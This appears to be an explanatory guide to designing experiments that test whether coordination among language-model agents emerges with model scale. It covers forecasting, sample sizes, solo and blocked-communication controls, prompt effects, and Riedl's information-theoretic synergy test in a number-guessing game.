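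To avoid adjusting such rules to suit the results, two of the researchers built the experiment separately and exchanged hashes of their plans and data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. They didn't follow this procedure perfectly, because one researcher saw some of the other's early results before doing most of the original runs. They followed it properly in a follow-up, which produced their most useful comparisons.

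### Choosing the models

The models should differ in size and in as little else as possible. Pythia, an open-weight family, comes close. Its models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and all learned from the same data, according to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025). The suite also includes extra training runs with different random seeds, so a researcher can check whether a jump between two sizes was due to chance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adds that every size saw the data in the same order and has 154 public checkpoints (snapshots saved during training).

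Pythia's weakness is that its models aren't very capable. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded models with fewer than 410 million parameters because they performed poorly, and even the largest might never complete a parcel.

OLMo-2 is a more capable family, with models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public versions of each size from several stages of training, starting with the base model, before any post-training. The models differ in more than size, since their names contain three release dates, from November 2024 to April 2025, and the list includes an extra stage of post-training for the smallest model. The researcher should also check how much text each model was trained on.

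Testing both base and post-trained versions helps show where an ability comes from. If the base models get better at the parcel task as they get larger, post-training can't be the reason. If only the post-trained models improve with size, size may help only when combined with post-training.

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researcher should give both versions the game as an unfinished transcript. The researcher can then measure the probability each version assigns to a correct next action. A base model might still fail because the format is unfamiliar, so if larger base models do no better than smaller ones, that is weaker evidence against an effect of scale than an improvement would be for one.

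### Forecasting the largest model

Each parcel gets two scores: the share of its five items that are right, and whether the whole parcel is right. As in the ten-step cooking example, the all-or-nothing score can jump while the share of correct items rises steadily. The table uses invented results for the three smaller models to forecast the fourth model's results.

| Parameters | Right items | Complete parcels |
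|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 3% |
| 7 billion | 67% | 14% |
| 13 billion | 73% | 21% |
| 32 billion (forecast) | 79% | 31% |

The researcher forecasts p, the share of right items, by fitting a straight line to ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] against the logarithm of the number of parameters. If mistakes are independent, the share of parcels with all five items right is p⁵. They probably aren't independent, because a clerk that never sends the order gets all five items wrong, so the researcher should check p⁵ against the small models' actual results.

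The researcher should publish the forecast before testing the largest model. A result near 31% would be ordinary improvement, even though it is ten times the smallest model's score, while a result of 70% would need another explanation. A forecast based on only three models should have a wide margin of error, and testing models of intermediate sizes would improve it a lot.

Measuring success rates near zero requires a different method. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which keeps sampling until the model succeeds. If that typically takes 1,000 attempts, the success rate is about 0.1%. PassUntil also makes these low rates predictable from small models.

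The same work reports that scores based on probabilities made results on five common benchmarks over 80% predictable from experiments with 0.01% of the final compute. That research was about choosing training data, not teamwork. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that it isn't obvious which probability to use when the model has to write a whole answer. The parcel task has this problem too, since a clerk can describe an order correctly in many ways.

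### How many episodes the test needs

An episode is one complete attempt at the task. To tell a success rate of p₁ from one of p₂, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For success rates of 20% and 30%, this is

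7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290 episodes per model

Distinguishing a model that shows the behaviour in 20% of episodes from one that shows it in 25% would take about 1,090 episodes per model. With 50 episodes per model, a common number in this field, a researcher would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. The true rate would have to rise to about 45% for that chance to reach 80%.

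Four model sizes in two versions make eight models, which need 2,320 episodes for the main test. Repeating the test under six controls brings the total to 16,240 episodes, or about 325,000 model calls at 20 calls per episode. Abrahamsson and colleagues paid $43.60 for 800 runs of their follow-up through a commercial service. At that rate, 16,240 episodes would cost about $900, though the price for other models and longer tasks could be very different. Running the controls on only the smallest and largest models would save most of the effort.

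Each episode counts as one observation, however many agents take part. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) draw this conclusion about groups of interacting agents in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They had eight copies of a Qwen model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and answer a short personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted about 0.92 points more than those of copies that had the same private briefings but never talked.

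The rule is sound because two agents reading the same messages tend to make the same mistakes, so 290 parcels give 290 observations rather than 580. The experiment is a weaker argument for the rule. Copies that wrote privately, with the same number of model calls, showed about three quarters of the extra shift, so much of it seems to come from writing at length.

### Can the agents do the task alone?

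*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a group pattern doesn't identify the rule that produced it. To find that rule, the researcher has to change one thing at a time and see what happens to the pattern.

A larger model might complete more parcels only because it reads orders more carefully. A solo baseline tests this by letting one agent see all the information and pack the parcel itself, with as many model calls as the pair had. Suppose solo success rises from 60% in a small model to 95% in a large one, while pair success rises from 20% to 30%. Pairs achieve about a third of the solo rate at both sizes, so they may have improved because the agents work better individually, without coordinating any better.

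The same comparison shows whether communication helps. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had groups of five copies of a model predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test each function at only eight points. Some groups had a message board, which the prompt mentioned without telling the agents to use it. A perfect score was 1, and always predicting the average scored 0.5.

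Across 13 models, those that scored higher working alone tended to post more messages on a shared message board, but only three clearly gained from having it. Gemini 4 Argon's score rose from 0.629 alone to 0.943 with the board, while GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.113 and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.104. Claude Fable 5.1 agents usually solved the problem independently and then posted a summary, too late to help the other agents. A researcher who only counted messages would have mistaken these posts for coordination.

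### Does the communication matter?

Blocking communication shows whether the agents depend on it. In the parcel task, the message tool would appear to work but deliver nothing. If pairs still completed many parcels, they would have to be guessing or using information the researcher had overlooked.

Abrahamsson and colleagues made the agents' shared note store private without changing the prompt or the commands. GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell to zero in both versions of the experiment, from 49 of 50 in one and 47 of 50 in the other. The agents still saved and looked for notes, so the loss of sharing explains the whole drop.

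Blocking messages also removes text from an agent's prompt, and extra text can affect a model whatever it is about. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) controls for this by replacing the other agents' views with irrelevant Wikipedia passages. In the parcel task, the researcher could deliver messages from a different order. If these helped as much as the real messages, the content of the real messages wouldn't explain the improvement.

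When agents fail to cooperate, it also helps to test separately whether they share information and whether they use it. In 100 runs of the original version of the shared-store experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents that each had half of a problem never saved their results, and no pair succeeded. When the researchers put each partner's result in the store in advance, the pairs succeeded in all 50 runs. The model could use a partner's information but didn't supply its own, which a test that recorded only joint success would have missed.

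### How much does the prompt contribute?

Models of every size should play the game with a minimal prompt, which gives only the rules and the scoring, and with a detailed one that explains how to work together. Comparing the results shows whether a model can invent a plan itself or only follow one it is given.

Even an ordinary instruction can affect whether agents interact. The prompt in the shared-store experiment included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting". When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed it, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, in both versions. All the agents with half a problem looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the clause, none looked again after its partner had saved something. The clause doesn't mention other agents, so a researcher could easily have overlooked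 it and called the behaviour spontaneous.

Eichhorn and colleagues found a similar effect. In one experiment they removed the message board and gave the agents a shared folder that the prompt didn't mention. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. When it held a note from a fictitious agent asking to share data, four of the five models wrote replies in at least some runs.

### Would it work with a stranger, or in a new game?

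Copies of one model may succeed because they share habits, so each size also needs partners from other families. Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, where every group consisted of copies. Using the same outside partners for every size also makes the clerk's results easier to compare, because in self-play the packer changes with size too, and a better packer can make the clerk look better. The researcher should use at least two outside partners in case one shares the tested model's habits.

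*Agentic Large Language Models* warns that models can do well from memory if test materials have leaked into their training data. To check whether a model's success depends on familiar wording, the researcher can rename the actions and objects, so that the clerk sends "patterns" and the packer fills "trays". The solo agent should play the renamed version too, because the new words may make the rules harder to follow.

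A stronger test is a new game that changes the task but still requires agents to share information. For example, one agent might see a map while the other drives. Memory probes, such as Chirra and colleagues' questions about game layouts, can show whether a model recognises a published game.

### Information that only the group has

These controls can show that agents succeed together and need each other's messages. Whether a group has any structure beyond its members' individual behaviour is a separate question. Riedl (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used information theory to develop a test for this.

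Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is what remains once X is known. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Seeing the coin gives 1 bit of information about the result, and seeing a different coin gives none.

The XOR of two random bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

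| First bit | Second bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the first bit alone gives no information about it. Neither does the second. Together, the two bits determine the answer, so they give 1 bit of information. Information that several sources provide only jointly is called synergy. If both bits were copies of the answer, each would give the full 1 bit of information and the second would add nothing to the first. This is called redundancy.

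Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This differs from emergence with scale, so a claim about scale would require running the test at several model sizes.

### The number-guessing game

In Riedl's game, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many agents are playing.

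If ten agents' guesses must add up to 55 and everyone guesses 5, the total of 50 is too low. If everyone then guesses 6, the total of 60 is too high. Agents that all reason the same way can alternate like this indefinitely. They would succeed if five of them guessed 5 and the other five guessed 6.

Success doesn't prove that the agents have taken on such roles. If each agent chose 5 or 6 by tossing a coin, exactly five would choose 6 in about a quarter of rounds (252 ÷ 1,024), and the group would probably hit 55 within a few rounds. In Riedl's first trials, making GPT-4.1's answers more random raised its success rate.

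The test he calls the practical criterion therefore looks at the guesses themselves:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Vₜ is the group's error in round t (its total minus the target). X₁,ₜ is how far the first agent's guess was from an equal share of the target, and so on for the others. S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess gives separately. For instance, if the group's error gives 0.6 bits about the next error and each of the ten agents' guesses gives 0.04 bits, S is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

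A negative score is inconclusive. If each agent gave 0.1 bits, S would be −0.4, but the agents might all be giving the same 0.1 bits, which the formula would subtract ten times. Riedl and Rosas warn that a positive score can also mislead when the individual terms are close to zero, because it may show only that the group's total is predictable. They recommend first running the whole analysis on invented data, including XOR, to check that it finds synergy where it exists.

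### The shuffled comparisons

Chance patterns in a short game make mutual information look larger than it is, so Riedl compares each real score with scores from shuffled data. One method swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This leaves each round's total unchanged but destroys any stable roles, such as one agent always guessing low. Another method rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts the way agents adjust to one another over time. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the pattern the shuffle disrupted probably contributed to it.

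He also compared the groups with simulated agents that follow a simple search rule and ignore one another. This comparison matters because all ten agents get the same feedback, so their guesses can move together without any coordination.

### What the prompts changed

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and asked agents to think about what others might guess.

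With personas, more groups had agents whose guesses differed consistently. With the instruction to think about others, even more groups did, and the guesses of any three agents were more informative about the group's next error. But groups succeeded about equally often with all three prompts. The third prompt also instructed agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to "complement the group", so any roles that appeared came at least partly from the prompt.

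The evidence for synergy is weaker than some of the p-values suggest. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The result became highly significant only when Riedl combined the groups. The combined result may reflect a small average effect, but a researcher could not use the test to tell whether a particular group had synergy.

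The choice of analysis also affects which prompt seems to produce the most synergy. A related test of pairs of agents found synergy in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the instruction to think about others. When Riedl used finer categories and subtracted the behaviour of the simulated agents, only the groups told to think about others still showed significant synergy. A researcher who chose the analysis after seeing the results could therefore credit either personas or the instruction to think about others.

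### Results by model

Riedl repeated the game with four other models, using about 100 groups for each prompt. The table shows how often they succeeded, in percent.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51 | 71 | 58 |

The two Llama models come from one family, and the gap between them is far too large to be chance. Most 8B groups alternated between too high and too low. This is good evidence that the larger Llama plays the game better, but two model sizes can't show whether performance rises steadily or suddenly with scale, so they don't support the "ToM-capacity threshold" that Riedl's summary suggests. He also tested no base models and had no solo baseline to show how much of the gap comes from following the feedback more accurately.

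The other two models can't show the effect of size alone, because they also differ from Llama in training. Qwen3 is more than three times as large as Llama 70B but did slightly worse with two of the three prompts. Its agents also got stuck on how 8 could be too low when 9 was too high, without recognising that the others' guesses had changed, so Riedl added an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

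Synergy didn't follow success closely either. Gemini had the best success rates, but combining its groups' p-values on the practical criterion gave no evidence of synergy. A test of its typical score did give evidence of synergy for two of the three prompts. A better study would run this game on all four sizes of OLMo-2, in both base and post-trained versions, with a prompt that doesn't mention roles.

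### What each result would show

The table applies to both the parcel task and the guessing game, provided the researcher fixed the analysis in advance and ran enough episodes.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The smooth score rises with size and the largest model matches its forecast | Performance improves predictably with scale, even if complete successes seem to jump |
| The largest model clearly beats its forecast on both scores, in several training runs | The ability emerged with scale in this family and task, provided the controls rule out other causes |
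| Only the post-trained versions improve with size | Size may help, but there is no evidence that it is enough without post-training |
| Solo and team scores rise in proportion | The models are better at the task, but not necessarily at coordinating |
| Blocking messages makes no difference | The agents succeed without communicating |
| Larger models do better only with the detailed prompt | They are better at following a plan for teamwork, but may not be able to invent one |
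| Copies succeed together but fail with other families | They rely on shared habits |
| Team scores fall after renaming but solo scores don't | The teamwork depends on familiar wording |
| The gain with size also appears in new games and with unfamiliar partners | The models have a more general ability to coordinate |
| The group has more synergy than the shuffled data but succeeds no more often | The group has structure, but there is no evidence that it helps |
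| Every size scores near zero on both measures | The test is too hard to show an effect of size |
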